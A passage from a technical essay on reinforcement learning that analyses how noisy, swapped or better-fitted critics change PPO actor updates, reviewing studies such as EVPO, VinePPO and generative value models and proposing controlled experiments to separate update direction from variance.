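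With fresh noise, the program draws a new random number ξ for every state in every batch, with mean zero and variance σ². With γ = 1, replacing V by V + ξ adds this to the advantage:

−ξ_t + (1−λ) Σ_{l≥0} λ^l ξ_{t+l+1}

The added noise averages to zero in the advantage estimate at any λ. In a long episode, it increases the estimate's variance by 2σ²/(1+λ), which is σ² at λ = 1 and 2σ² at λ = 0.

This assumes that the program draws one noise value per state and uses it in both residuals that contain V(s_t). If it queries the critic separately for each residual and draws new noise each time, the noise no longer cancels between neighbouring residuals, and the added variance is 2σ²/(1−λ²), which is 20 times as large at λ = 0.95.

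The noise should also stay out of the critic's training. Many PPO implementations compute the critic's regression targets from the advantages, so noise added to the advantages can end up in the targets. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) warns that noise in the value computation makes the updates of both networks more variable. Adding noise to the rewards, as *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) does to encourage exploration, also changes what the critic learns.

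With fixed noise, the program draws one number per state and keeps it for the whole run, so the errors no longer average out when λ < 1. Suppose two long branches differ in value by 1 and the critic is correct apart from the noise. At λ = 0.95, the error in the difference between their targets has a standard deviation of 0.23σ. Noise with σ = 3 would reverse the agent's preference in about 7% of runs, and noise with σ = 10 in about 33%. Each run tests only one wrong critic, so an experimenter needs several noise draws to see the typical effect.

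These percentages assume that errors in neighbouring states are independent. If all states on a branch share one error, the standard deviation rises to 1.4σ. An experimenter can make similar states share errors by adding the output of a small random network to the critic's output. In CoinRun, this is more useful than adding a separate random number for each exact screen, because the same screen rarely appears twice and per-screen noise would act almost like fresh noise.

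A constant offset can change how the agent explores, even at λ = 1. Suppose the policy with one weight chooses L with probability 0.9 and both actions earn the same reward. If the critic is too low by c, the update adds 0.1c to the log-odds of L nine times out of ten and subtracts 0.9c otherwise. If the critic is too high by c, the signs reverse. Both updates have mean zero and the same variance, but the most common step makes L more likely when the critic is too low and less likely when it is too high. Chung and colleagues found that this difference can determine which policy training ends with (a later section describes their experiments).

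*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures the tendency to commit to one action by the committal rate, how fast the probability of the other actions would shrink if the agent kept drawing the same one. It cites earlier suggestions that baselines may help more by reducing committal behaviour than by reducing variance.

Language models show a similar pattern in their entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), most updates lower entropy in methods with only positive advantages and raise it in methods with only negative ones. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more gave the worst loss of entropy. That experiment is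 weaker evidence about offsets because discarding data by the sign of the advantage changes the average update.

### When noise alone changes the policy

Fresh noise adds only variance to the update, but variance can move the policy in a consistent direction. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that receives a reward of 1 for every response, so that the average update is zero. They prove that expected entropy falls at each step if entropy is a concave function of the weights along every possible update. Under the same condition, expected entropy also falls with a reward of −1, because although single updates tend to raise entropy, rare large drops outweigh the increases.

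The concavity condition is restrictive. The one-weight policy satisfies it only while neither action has a probability above 82%.

PPO's clipping can also change the policy's entropy when advantages are random. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considers random advantages that are symmetric around zero and independent of the response. These have no first-order effect on entropy without clipping, but the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it, provided the policy concentrates its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do.

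Qwen-Math models have made large gains on a mathematics test even when trained with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on such rewards as conflicting and questions whether clipping provides a useful learning signal. An experiment with a noised critic therefore needs a group trained on noise alone.

### What noise does to explained variance and to the signal

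Fresh noise is independent of the returns and of the critic's existing errors, so it adds σ² to the variance of the prediction errors. Explained variance becomes

EV_noised = EV − σ²/Var(G)

If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds half the time, Var(G) is 0.25. Noise with σ = 0.3 then lowers explained variance by 0.36, and noise with σ = 10 lowers it by 400.

Many PPO programs standardize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset at λ = 1. As noted earlier, the division shortens the step when the critic is poor. The table shows how far noise shrinks the useful signal through this division, assuming λ = 1, a 50% success rate and a critic that was no better than a constant before the experimenter added noise.

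| σ | Loss of explained variance | Standard deviation of advantages | Useful signal after standardizing, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1/1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.12 | 1/2.2 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.04 | 1/6.1 |
| 10 | 400 | 10.01 | 1/20 |

The shrinkage is larger with a better critic, about 28-fold at σ = 10 if explained variance was 0.5. GRPO has a similar effect within each group. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that prompts with highly variable rewards contribute smaller advantages.

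At σ = 10, the reward pushes the policy about as much over 150 standardized updates as over seven or eight ordinary ones. An untrained agent would hardly learn anything in that time, whatever else the noise did. A weaker signal alone should leave an agent that already performs well where it is. For its performance to collapse, the noise must also push the policy away faster than the weakened signal can pull it back.

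### The FrozenLake experiment

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of a noised critic. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for malformed answers.

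They took the converged checkpoint at step 200 and trained it for another 150 steps, adding independent Gaussian noise to every critic output. The noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average absolute value of a state was about 0.5. The success rate fell further with each increase in noise and collapsed completely at σ = 10. They concluded that critic quality causally affects the actor's performance, and that negative explained variance reliably indicates a harmful critic.

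The first conclusion has some support, because they changed the critic's output themselves and started every run from the same checkpoint. But they don't report the number of seeds in this experiment or the spread between runs. The noise levels they list also start at 0.3, so they don't include a run that continues training without noise. That control is essential here, because further training can lower performance by itself.

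The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Explained variance can't exceed 1, so at σ = 1 it was already around −3 or lower. It was far below zero at three of the four noise levels, and at the fourth it may have been above or below zero, depending on how good the converged critic was. If performance kept falling as explained variance dropped from −3 to about −400, it doesn't seem to collapse at zero.

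It is also unclear whether the noise caused harm by making updates more variable, by weakening the useful signal, through PPO's clipping, or through a combination of these. With γ = λ = 1, as in Pan and colleagues' analysis, fresh noise can't change the average update before clipping and standardization. Their formula for PPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but they don't say whether their code does. They logged the gradient's length "pre-clipping", which suggests that the program caps it. A cap would also shrink the useful signal when noise makes the gradient longer. Their PPO clipping limits were uneven, at 0.20 below and 0.28 above, so the effects that Park and colleagues describe could also have contributed.

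### Removing noise early in training

Pan and colleagues also did the opposite of adding noise and tried to limit the effect of a poor critic early in training. In an ordinary PPO run on Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. This is only a correlation, since a new agent plays badly with any critic. To test the cause, they replaced the critic with the batch average early in training (for 50 steps on Sokoban), as described in the last section. In separate runs, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the actor started learning. Both changes made training faster and more stable.

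They say these results confirm that the gain came specifically from suppressing the critic's variance "rather than any secondary effect", because each run used the same seed and hardware as its PPO baseline. A shared seed can't establish this. The two runs' policies and data differ after the first update, so each comparison is still one pair of runs. A shared seed also can't separate the effect of lower variance from the effects of other things the intervention changed.

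One of those is the offset, since an untrained critic's estimates can be far too high or too low on average, and replacing them with the average return removes this error as well as the noise. The other is the amount of data, since the 200 steps of critic training used fresh rollouts and lasted as long as the entire FrozenLake run. A fair comparison would give ordinary PPO the same number of extra rollouts. In Sokoban, the replacement also ended about 100 steps before the period of low explained variance ended in the ordinary run, so the gain can't have required avoiding that whole period.

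### Is zero the tipping point?

Pan and colleagues prove that the sign of explained variance determines whether the critic or the average return gives less variable advantages. Write the return as G = V^π(s) + ε, where V^π is the true value and ε is luck with variance R. Let P_A be the variance of the critic's error, and let P_B be the variance of the true values across states, which is the error of using one average for all of them. Then Var(G) = P_B + R. If the critic's error is independent of the luck, the variance of G minus the critic's output is P_A + R, so

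EV = 1 − (P_A + R)/(P_B + R) = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R)

This is positive exactly when P_A < P_B. The proof is correct, but it covers the variance of the advantages, not the variance of the actor's update, which multiplies each advantage by a gradient. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the true value the variance-minimizing baseline. Chung and colleagues show that the exact variance-minimizing baseline for the basic policy gradient is the average return weighted by the squared length of each action's gradient.

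The difference can be large. Suppose the one-weight policy chooses L with probability 0.9, and L returns 1 while R returns 0. Using the state's true value, 0.9, as the baseline gives the update a variance of 0.058. A baseline of 0.5 gives a variance of 0.014, and a baseline of 0.1 gives zero. The advantages have the same variance in all three cases and explained variance is always 0, so it doesn't reflect the difference in update variance.

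A critic with negative explained variance can also be informative. If its values deviate from the average in the right direction but three times too far, P_A is four times P_B, yet mixing one part of this critic with two parts of the average return gives the true value exactly. Pan and colleagues describe the choice between the two estimates as a Kalman filter, a method that weights noisy estimates by their reliability. Their weights are optimal only if the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated, but in this example the errors are correlated.

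### A critic that switches on and off

Pan and colleagues built their training method, EVPO, on this result. For each prompt, EVPO computes explained variance from the batch. If the explained variance is positive, EVPO uses the critic as the baseline, and otherwise it uses the average return. They compared EVPO with PPO and StarPO-S, which use a critic, and with GRPO and its variant DAPO, which don't. WebShop is the simulated online shop. The MATH column covers competition problems, for which they used a 7-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages of successful attempts.

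| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| StarPO-S | 45.5 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

EVPO came first on every task, and its lead on Sokoban is large. But each score is the best validation result of a run, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and Pan and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between seeds. On MATH, EVPO's 3.1-point lead over DAPO is about one standard error of the difference, even if all 512 attempts were independent. Pan and colleagues also tuned the learning rates on a single seed, using PPO's gain over the untrained model, which may have favoured PPO and EVPO over the methods without a critic.

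EVPO used the critic more often as training went on, except on FrozenLake, where the trend reversed around step 80 as training stagnated. Pan and colleagues also tried switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but none worked as well as zero. They report that with a positive threshold, training went normally at first and collapsed later.

This last result is hard to explain by variance. A threshold of 0.2 changes the baseline only in batches where explained variance is between 0 and 0.2, and there the critic's advantages have at least 80% of the variance of advantages computed from the average return. Such a small difference is unlikely to have caused the collapse, which may instead come from variation between runs or a change in the update direction. EVPO can change the direction because it chooses each baseline using the returns of the same actions, whereas the baseline proof requires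 a baseline that doesn't depend on the action.

### Noise that improved performance

In another experiment, noise made agents much better. Hu, Hu and Liao (2021), in *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft. Their starting point was MAPPO, a version of PPO in which all agents share one critic. One method gave the critic a random vector for each agent as an extra input. The other mixed a random number for each agent into its standardized advantages, with a weight of 0.05 or 0.06 in most scenarios. These are median win rates, from five runs per experiment:

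| Scenario | MAPPO | Noise in the critic's input | Noise in the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 15% | 91% | 90% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 25% | 89% | 85% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56% | 87% | 72% |
| Average of nine harder scenarios | 64.9% | 95.5% | 93.2% |

Hu and colleagues think the noise stops agents from overfitting to advantages that mostly reflect what their teammates did. But their program draws each agent's random number only once, before training, so the advantage noise is a constant offset. The program adds this offset after standardizing the advantages, so standardization doesn't remove it. Some agents therefore receive slightly higher advantages throughout training and others slightly lower ones, which could change how they explore.

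When noise was added to the critic's input, entropy fell more slowly than without noise, which is consistent with the noise affecting exploration. Reshuffling the noise every 100 episodes worked about as well as keeping it fixed, but Hu and colleagues advise against frequent changes because they may make learning unstable. They tuned the amount of noise for each scenario, sometimes setting it to zero, so the gains are partly due to tuning. The experiment is still good evidence that critic errors can help when they are small and persistent, even though large, freshly drawn errors do harm.

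### A dose-response experiment

A better version of the FrozenLake experiment would choose the noise levels by their effect on explained variance. If the critic starts at 0.5 and the agent succeeds half the time, σ = 0.25, 0.35, 0.5 and 1 lower it to about 0.25, 0, −0.5 and −3.5. The experimenter should set γ = λ = 1, draw one number per stored state, reuse it in every pass over the batch and keep it out of the critic's targets. Using the same random draws at every noise level, multiplied by σ, makes the levels easier to compare. Each seed then needs these arms, all starting from the same checkpoint:

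| Arm | Advantages the actor receives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Clean | What does further training do by itself? |
| Average return | Return minus the batch average | Is the noised critic worse than no critic? |
| Noise with full signal | Noised, divided by the clean standard deviation | What does the noise do? |
| Noise with standardization | Noised, divided by the noised standard deviation | What happens in an ordinary PPO program? |
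| Weak signal | Clean, divided by the noised standard deviation | Is a smaller signal enough to cause the harm? |
| Noise alone | The noise from the full-signal arm, without the reward | Where does the noise push the policy? |
| Larger batch | As in the full-signal arm, with more rollouts | Does averaging remove the harm? |
| Fixed noise | One draw per state for the whole run | Do lasting errors act differently? |
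| Offset | Clean, plus or minus a constant | Does the average error affect exploration? |

Comparing the noised critic with the average return tests the tipping point. If the sign of explained variance decides whether a critic helps, the noised critic should do better than the average return below σ = 0.35 and worse above it. A steady decline with increasing noise would not be enough to show a tipping point.

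The larger batch tests whether the harm comes from variance. Wei and colleagues distinguish how well an estimator's average update aligns with the true gradient from how much noise there is around that average. A larger batch reduces only the noise. In this example, restoring the original noise level takes roughly 1.5, 2, 3 and 9 times as many rollouts at the four levels of σ. At σ = 10 it would take about 800 times as many, which is another reason to use smaller doses of noise. If the larger batch doesn't restore performance, clipping or the optimizer may be the cause.

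The experimenter should also run the fixed-noise arm at λ = 0.95, where larger batches can't correct its errors. Every arm needs the same measurements, including entropy during training, the share of clipped updates, and behaviour on test levels that separate the candidate goals. The experimenter should repeat all the arms from an early checkpoint, because noise too weak to remove a behaviour from a trained agent can still stop a new agent from learning it.

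## Swapping in a different critic

Adding noise makes a critic worse by a chosen amount, but it doesn't separate the parts of the critic's output, which combines the average return, the differences between states and the network's own errors. An experimenter can remove these separately by swapping in other sources of value estimates.

| Replacement | What it removes | Compare with | What the difference measures |
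|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All value estimates | Batch mean | Effect of subtracting the average return |
| Batch mean | Differences between states | Intact critic | Effect of estimates for individual states |
| Sampled returns from the same state | The network's errors | Intact critic | Effect of those errors |
| Better-fitted critic | Some of the network's errors | Intact critic | Effect of a more accurate network |
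| Another seed's critic | The match between critic and policy | Intact critic | Effect of fitting the critic to this run |
| Critic trained on another reward | That match, and the information about the right reward | Another seed's critic | Effect of the reward information in the critic |

The last column holds only if λ, the discount, the amount of data and the number of updates stay the same. At λ = 1, all six replacements are baselines and can change only how noisy the updates are. At lower λ they also enter the target, so if an experiment changes both λ and the critic, you can't tell which one caused the result. Published experiments that swap the critic nearly always change something else as well.

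### Constants and averages

The simplest replacements for the critic contain no information about individual states. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) kept PPO's clipping but removed the critic. Some agents trained on raw returns. Others trained on returns after subtracting a random number drawn from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the returns, a running average, or the batch mean. A further group also divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. The classical control tasks ranged from balancing a pole (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid run. Each configuration used ten seeds, and each run lasted a million environment steps.

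The agents without a critic all did about equally well. Ordinary PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. At face value, state-by-state estimates help a lot, while subtracting the average return makes little difference.

However, PPO used λ = 0.95, a discount of 0.99 and rollouts of 128 steps, while the other agents used full returns, no discount and whole episodes. With eight parallel environments and HalfCheetah's 1,000-step episodes, a million steps gives PPO about 980 batches and the other agents 125, so PPO's actor received almost eight times as many updates.

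The team also ran PPO with both rollout lengths and both discounts. The discount made little difference, but short rollouts were essential on HalfCheetah, helped on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and hurt on CartPole. So much of PPO's lead on HalfCheetah could come from bootstrapping or more frequent updates rather than from a better baseline. The HalfCheetah results also can't be used to rank the simple baselines, because no agent without a critic learned the task when rewards were undiscounted.

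When GRPO is used to train a language model, the responses in a group share a prompt. De Oliveira and colleagues instead grouped episodes from parallel environments with different starting states, so their group average was the mean of a small batch. Groups of eight generally did better than larger ones, and this largely held at equal numbers of updates. The team suspects that larger groups mix less comparable episodes.

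*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic with a batch average and with an average for each prompt, using a 35-billion-parameter language model. With one response per prompt, the critic-based method averaged 80.9 on seven tests, while two methods that subtract a batch average scored 70.4 and 67.4. With eight responses per prompt, the score was 80.5 with the critic and 76.4 with the group average for each prompt. The critic's lead was therefore 10.5 points over the better batch-average method but only 4.1 points over the group average. One would expect this if much of the critic's contribution is an estimate of how hard each prompt is, because the group average also reflects that difficulty.

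These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the methods differed in other ways. S3AC also uses the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. In a separate comparison with eight responses per prompt, choosing prompts at random lowered its score from 80.5 to 79.0, so prompt selection may explain about a third of the 4.1 points. The method without a critic had an extra mechanism for controlling entropy.

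S3AC also uses its critic as more than a baseline. For a response of T tokens, the actor uses λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T), which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's target, whatever the length of the response. The critic's values for later tokens supply the rest, so swapping the critic could change the direction of the average update.

### Sampling returns from every step

A group average estimates the value of the prompt but not of the states that follow. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated values throughout the response by sampling. A language model can resume from any point in a text, so the current policy wrote nine new continuations from the start of each reasoning step. Their average reward replaced the value network's output. Every token in a step received the same advantage, which was the estimate after the step minus the estimate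 before it. The actor didn't train on the continuations.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both a 1.1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model, on the MATH competition problems and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The gap was wider on MATH. With VinePPO, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and the larger one in about a third. Each step took up to five times as long as a PPO step with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less time overall, by factors of 3.0 and 1.5.

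The team also compared PPO's value network with true values estimated from 256 continuations per state. Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate an accurate critic. But when the team sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one at a rate close to chance for most of training. Most reasoning steps barely change the probability of success, so a network can predict returns well from the problem alone. The value network's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while the errors of the sampled estimates shrank.

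This doesn't establish that the network's poor ranking held PPO back. Kazemnejad and colleagues state that the two methods differ only in value estimation, but PPO ran at λ = 1, where its advantage is G − V(s_t). VinePPO replaces V(s_t), and it also replaces the observed reward G with an average over continuations from the next state. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a step, so that the true advantage is zero. The estimates then have these variances:

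| Advantage estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Observed reward minus the exact value | 0.250 |
| Observed reward minus the average of nine continuations | 0.278 |
| Average of nine continuations after the step minus average of nine before it | 0.056 |

Even a perfect baseline leaves a variance of 0.25, because G depends on chance in the rest of the response. Most of VinePPO's noise reduction therefore comes from replacing G, which swapping the baseline cannot do. An arm that used the sampled values only as a baseline, as in the middle row, would isolate the effect of the network's errors, but by this calculation it might gain little.

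The variance of single advantages is only part of the explanation. With one continuation instead of nine, the last row would rise to 0.5, yet VinePPO worked well even with few continuations. In PPO, every token in a response shares the same lucky or unlucky G, so the errors add up across the response. VinePPO prevents this by drawing new continuations at each step.

Before clipping and standardization, both methods have the same average update. Standardization then gives VinePPO a stronger signal because its advantages are less noisy. But VinePPO was also more accurate when both policies had the same KL divergence from the starting model, so larger steps alone can't explain its lead.

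VinePPO also used far more generated text. Both actors trained on 64 responses per question, but only VinePPO generated nine continuations for every reasoning step. An experimenter could train a value network on the same continuations. If that network did as well as the sampled values, the original network's problem would be too little data rather than an inability to represent the values.

### Better-fitted critics

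Training the critic more is a smaller intervention than replacing it. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) increased the number of regression steps the critic takes in each iteration of plain policy gradient, which has a critic but no clipping. They report that with this one change, it performed as well as PPO or better on all the standard continuous-control benchmarks and was less sensitive to other settings.

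This is a well-controlled comparison, because the critic gets more computation but no extra data and the actor's objective stays the same. It doesn't by itself show whether the gain came from steadier updates or from a change in their average direction. Repeating it at λ = 1 would distinguish these two explanations.

Wang and colleagues argue that PPO also works largely because it fits the critic better. PPO splits each batch into small pieces and passes over them several times, which gives the critic many updates, while clipping keeps the actor from changing too much. When they trained PPO on Hopper with whole batches, it failed and the value errors were large. That run is weaker evidence than the change to plain policy gradient, because it also reduced the number of actor updates.

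Their theory explains why smaller actor steps may not help the critic keep up. In chaotic systems, small differences in motion grow exponentially at a rate κ per time step. A change of size d in the actor's weights can then change the return by an amount proportional to d to the power −log γ / κ. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.02, this power is about 0.5, so an actor step 100 times smaller reduces the change in return by only a factor of 10.

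The number of critic steps also affects what counts as an intact critic. The default TRPO settings they list range from 5 critic steps per iteration in one software library to 80 in another, so a swap that improves on the intact critic in the first library might make no difference in the second.

For language models, fitting the critic more may not be enough. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, using ten seeds for each size. The error hardly changed with size but varied sharply between seeds. They then built a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The generative critic had lower errors than the ordinary critic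 at every size, and larger generative critics were more accurate.

They tested both critics on choosing the best of several continuations of the same text:

| Number of candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The improvement in the policy was much smaller. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the policy trained with the generative critic scored 51.9% in its only run. Three runs with an ordinary critic averaged 50.9%, with the best at 51.2%, and three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. Most of the generative critic's lead came from two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, its policy scored slightly below all three runs with an ordinary critic.

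The gain may be small partly because Shan and colleagues used λ = 1, where the critic's ranking of possible next steps can't change the average update. The same critic might matter more in VinePPO's formula, where the value after a step directly determines that step's advantage.

The generative critic also differed from the ordinary one in giving one value per segment of about 120 tokens instead of one per token, and in training first on reasoning written by GPT-5. The team estimates that an iteration with it takes 2.1 times as much computation as one of ordinary PPO, compared with 4.3 times for VinePPO. A comparison at equal computation would let the ordinary critic's run train for about twice as long.

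They motivate the design with a proof that, if a widely held conjecture is true, some value functions are too complex for a network of fixed depth to compute in a single pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit. But the proof uses specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that value functions in mathematical reasoning are this complex.

Shen and colleagues instead gave the critic better data to learn from before the actor started training. They trained one critic only on responses from the initial policy and another on responses from policies of different strengths. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for a policy after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses could therefore learn to treat length as a sign of failure.

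Both critics kept learning during the main run. The one with broader data predicted returns better at first, but the gap narrowed as the other adapted. After 1,600 steps, the policy trained with the broader-data critic averaged 80.78 on the seven tests, and the other averaged 79.86. The difference is small, and the team didn't assess how much results vary between seeds. The broader data also had five times as many responses and almost ten times as many tokens, so the gain could come from the amount of data rather than its breadth. Giving both critics the same number of tokens would test this.

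### Rescaling a foreign critic

A critic from another run may differ from the recipient's own critic in its units as well as in its ranking of states. If one reward function pays 10 for success and another pays 1, their critics' outputs will differ roughly tenfold even if they rank every state alike. At λ = 1 the wrong units add noise, and at lower λ they can reverse the update. In the earlier example with two branches, suppose the reward on branch L arrives after 5 steps and λ = 0.95. A foreign critic that values branch R above L by d gives an advantage gap of

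λ⁵ − (1 − λ⁵)d

With d = 1 the gap is 0.55, and the policy correctly learns to prefer L. With d = 10 the gap is −1.49, and the policy learns to prefer R. The foreign critic ranks the branches the same way in both cases, so the policy's preference changes only because of the units.

To control for this, the experimenter can train a shadow critic on the recipient's own returns without letting its output reach the actor. The foreign critic V_f is then rescaled to the shadow critic's mean m and standard deviation σ on the same states:

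V′(s) = m + (σ/σ_f) · (V_f(s) − m_f)

This preserves the foreign critic's ranking and the relative distances between its values. A stricter method keeps only the ranking. It gives the state that the foreign critic rates highest the shadow critic's highest value, and so on down the list. The results can differ noticeably:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow critic | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
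| Foreign critic | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Matched mean and spread | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Matched ranks | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both methods should set the scale from the previous batch, so that the baseline doesn't depend on the current actions. The value after an episode ends should stay at zero.

Fitting the foreign critic to the recipient's returns by regression, instead of matching the spread, can undo the swap. If the foreign critic's values are unrelated to those returns, the regression multiplies them by about zero, so every fitted value is close to the batch mean. If they are negatively related, the regression reverses the critic's ranking of states. Matching the spread magnifies tiny differences when the foreign critic is nearly constant on the states the recipient visits, so the experimenter should log the multiplier and set a limit on it in advance.

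Rescaling also removes part of the reward's effect through the critic, because that effect includes the scale of the critic's values. Measuring the natural indirect effect defined earlier therefore requires the original, unscaled critic. If only the unscaled swap changes the policy, the change probably comes from the size of the values rather than which states the critic assigns higher values.

### Running the other-reward swap

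Swapping in a critic trained on a different reward is the most direct test of whether the critic passes information about the goal to the policy.

1. Choose rewards A and B that give different returns in some of the training levels, such as a reward for the coin and a reward for the end wall. They should pay about equally often and end episodes under the same rule.
2. Train several donor agents on each reward, with separate actor and critic networks. Save the critic at every iteration, together with any running averages the program uses to normalize observations or rewards. Without these, the saved weights can give different outputs.
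3. Train recipients on reward A with their own critic, with the saved critics of another reward-A run, and with those of a reward-B run. Load the saved critics iteration by iteration, as in the replay described earlier.
4. Do the same for recipients with reward B, which completes the four-cell design from the discussion of mediation.
5. Run the foreign critics both unscaled and rescaled, at λ = 0.95 and at λ = 1, and test the finished policies on levels that separate the two goals.

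The important comparison is between the two kinds of foreign critic, because a mismatch between critic and policy can have a large effect on its own. Shan and colleagues tried GPT-5 as a critic without training it on the policy's results. Even with the policy's size and average success rate in the prompt, its squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic. Their ordinary critics also varied widely between seeds, so the experiment needs several donor critics for each reward.

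The experimenter can check whether both foreign critics fit the recipient's policy equally well by computing the returns the recipient's episodes would have earned under reward B and measuring the reward-B critic's explained variance on them. If that is 0.5, and another seed's reward-A critic also reaches 0.5 on the recipient's actual returns, the two critics fit the policy about equally well, so a difference between the finished policies more likely comes from the reward information. If the reward-B critic's explained variance is much lower, the experimenter can instead train the critic on reward B alongside the recipient, as described earlier, so that it adapts as the policy changes.

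Suppose reward-A recipients at λ = 0.95 go to the wall more often with a rescaled reward-B critic than with another seed's critic. That would be good evidence that the critic's ranking of states can shape the goal. If the difference disappears at λ = 1, it probably came from the average update. A null result is informative only if the two critics ranked the visited states differently, which the experimenter can check on a fixed set of states.

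None of the five studies compared here swaps in a critic trained on a different reward or moves a critic from one seed to another. Each keeps the task's reward and changes how the program estimates values. Other researchers may have tried these swaps. A related experiment, described in a later section, swaps bootstrap targets between yoked agents, one of which learns from the data the other collects.

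## Separating update direction from update variance

When agents retrained with a frozen, noised or swapped critic learn a different policy, the critic may have changed the direction of the average update or only the variance of individual updates around it. Comparing λ = 0.95 with λ = 1 hints at which one changed, but λ also affects the variance. An experimenter can measure direction and variance separately at one point in training, then retrain agents to see which one changed the policy.

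### Measuring updates at a fixed checkpoint

To compare critics, the experimenter keeps the weights of one saved actor fixed, collects many independent batches of rollouts, and computes the update each critic would give on each batch without applying it. For each critic, the average over batches estimates the update direction, and the spread between batches gives the variance. All the critics use the same rollouts, so differences between their updates can't come from the data.

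At λ = 1 this comparison is very precise because reward noise cancels. The updates from critics A and B on the same batch differ by the average of [V_B(s_t) − V_A(s_t)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t), which contains no rewards. Its expected value is zero by the baseline proof. If the measured average is clearly not zero, the code has a bug, such as a critic already trained on the batch.

At lower λ the average updates can differ, and their cosine measures how closely their directions match, from 1 if they point the same way to 0 if they are at right angles. But sampling noise lowers the cosine between independent estimates. Suppose the average update has length 1 and a single batch's update has a total variance of 9, summed over all weights. The updates from two independent batches then have a cosine of only about 0.1, even with the same critic. Averaging 100 batches for each estimate raises the cosine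 to about 0.92.

Using the same rollouts for both critics causes the opposite error, because the shared noise makes their updates look more alike than they are. Splitting the batches into two halves solves both problems. Let A₁ and A₂ be the average updates with critic A in the two halves, and B₁ and B₂ the same for critic B. Then

cos(A, B) ≈ ½(A₁·B₂ + A₂·B₁) / √( (A₁·A₂)(B₁·B₂) )

Every product combines different halves, whose noise is independent, so the noise adds nothing on average. In the earlier example with two choices, the wrong critic turned the update by 33 degrees, a cosine of 0.84. With 100 batches in each half and the noise above, the raw cosine between halves from different critics would be about 0.77. Dividing this by 0.92, the cosine between two halves from the same critic, recovers 0.84.

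The experimenter can put an error bar on the cosine by repeatedly resampling whole episodes with replacement from each half and recomputing it. Resampling single steps would make the interval too narrow, because steps within an episode are correlated. If the interval for A₁·A₂ includes zero, there are too few rollouts to draw any conclusion about direction.

The full covariance matrix is too large to be useful, because it has about 50 million distinct entries for a network with 10,000 weights. The total variance is a reasonable summary, but the experimenter should also measure the update's average and variance along directions that matter for the behaviour under study. In CoinRun, one such direction is the change in weights that most increases the probability of jumping towards a coin on a ledge. A critic could lower the total variance while raising the variance in that direction.

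### How bias and noise depend on batch size

The bias of an update is the difference between its average and a reference, such as the average at λ = 1, which the critic can't shift. If a single rollout gives an update with variance v, the expected squared distance between the reference g and an update from n rollouts is

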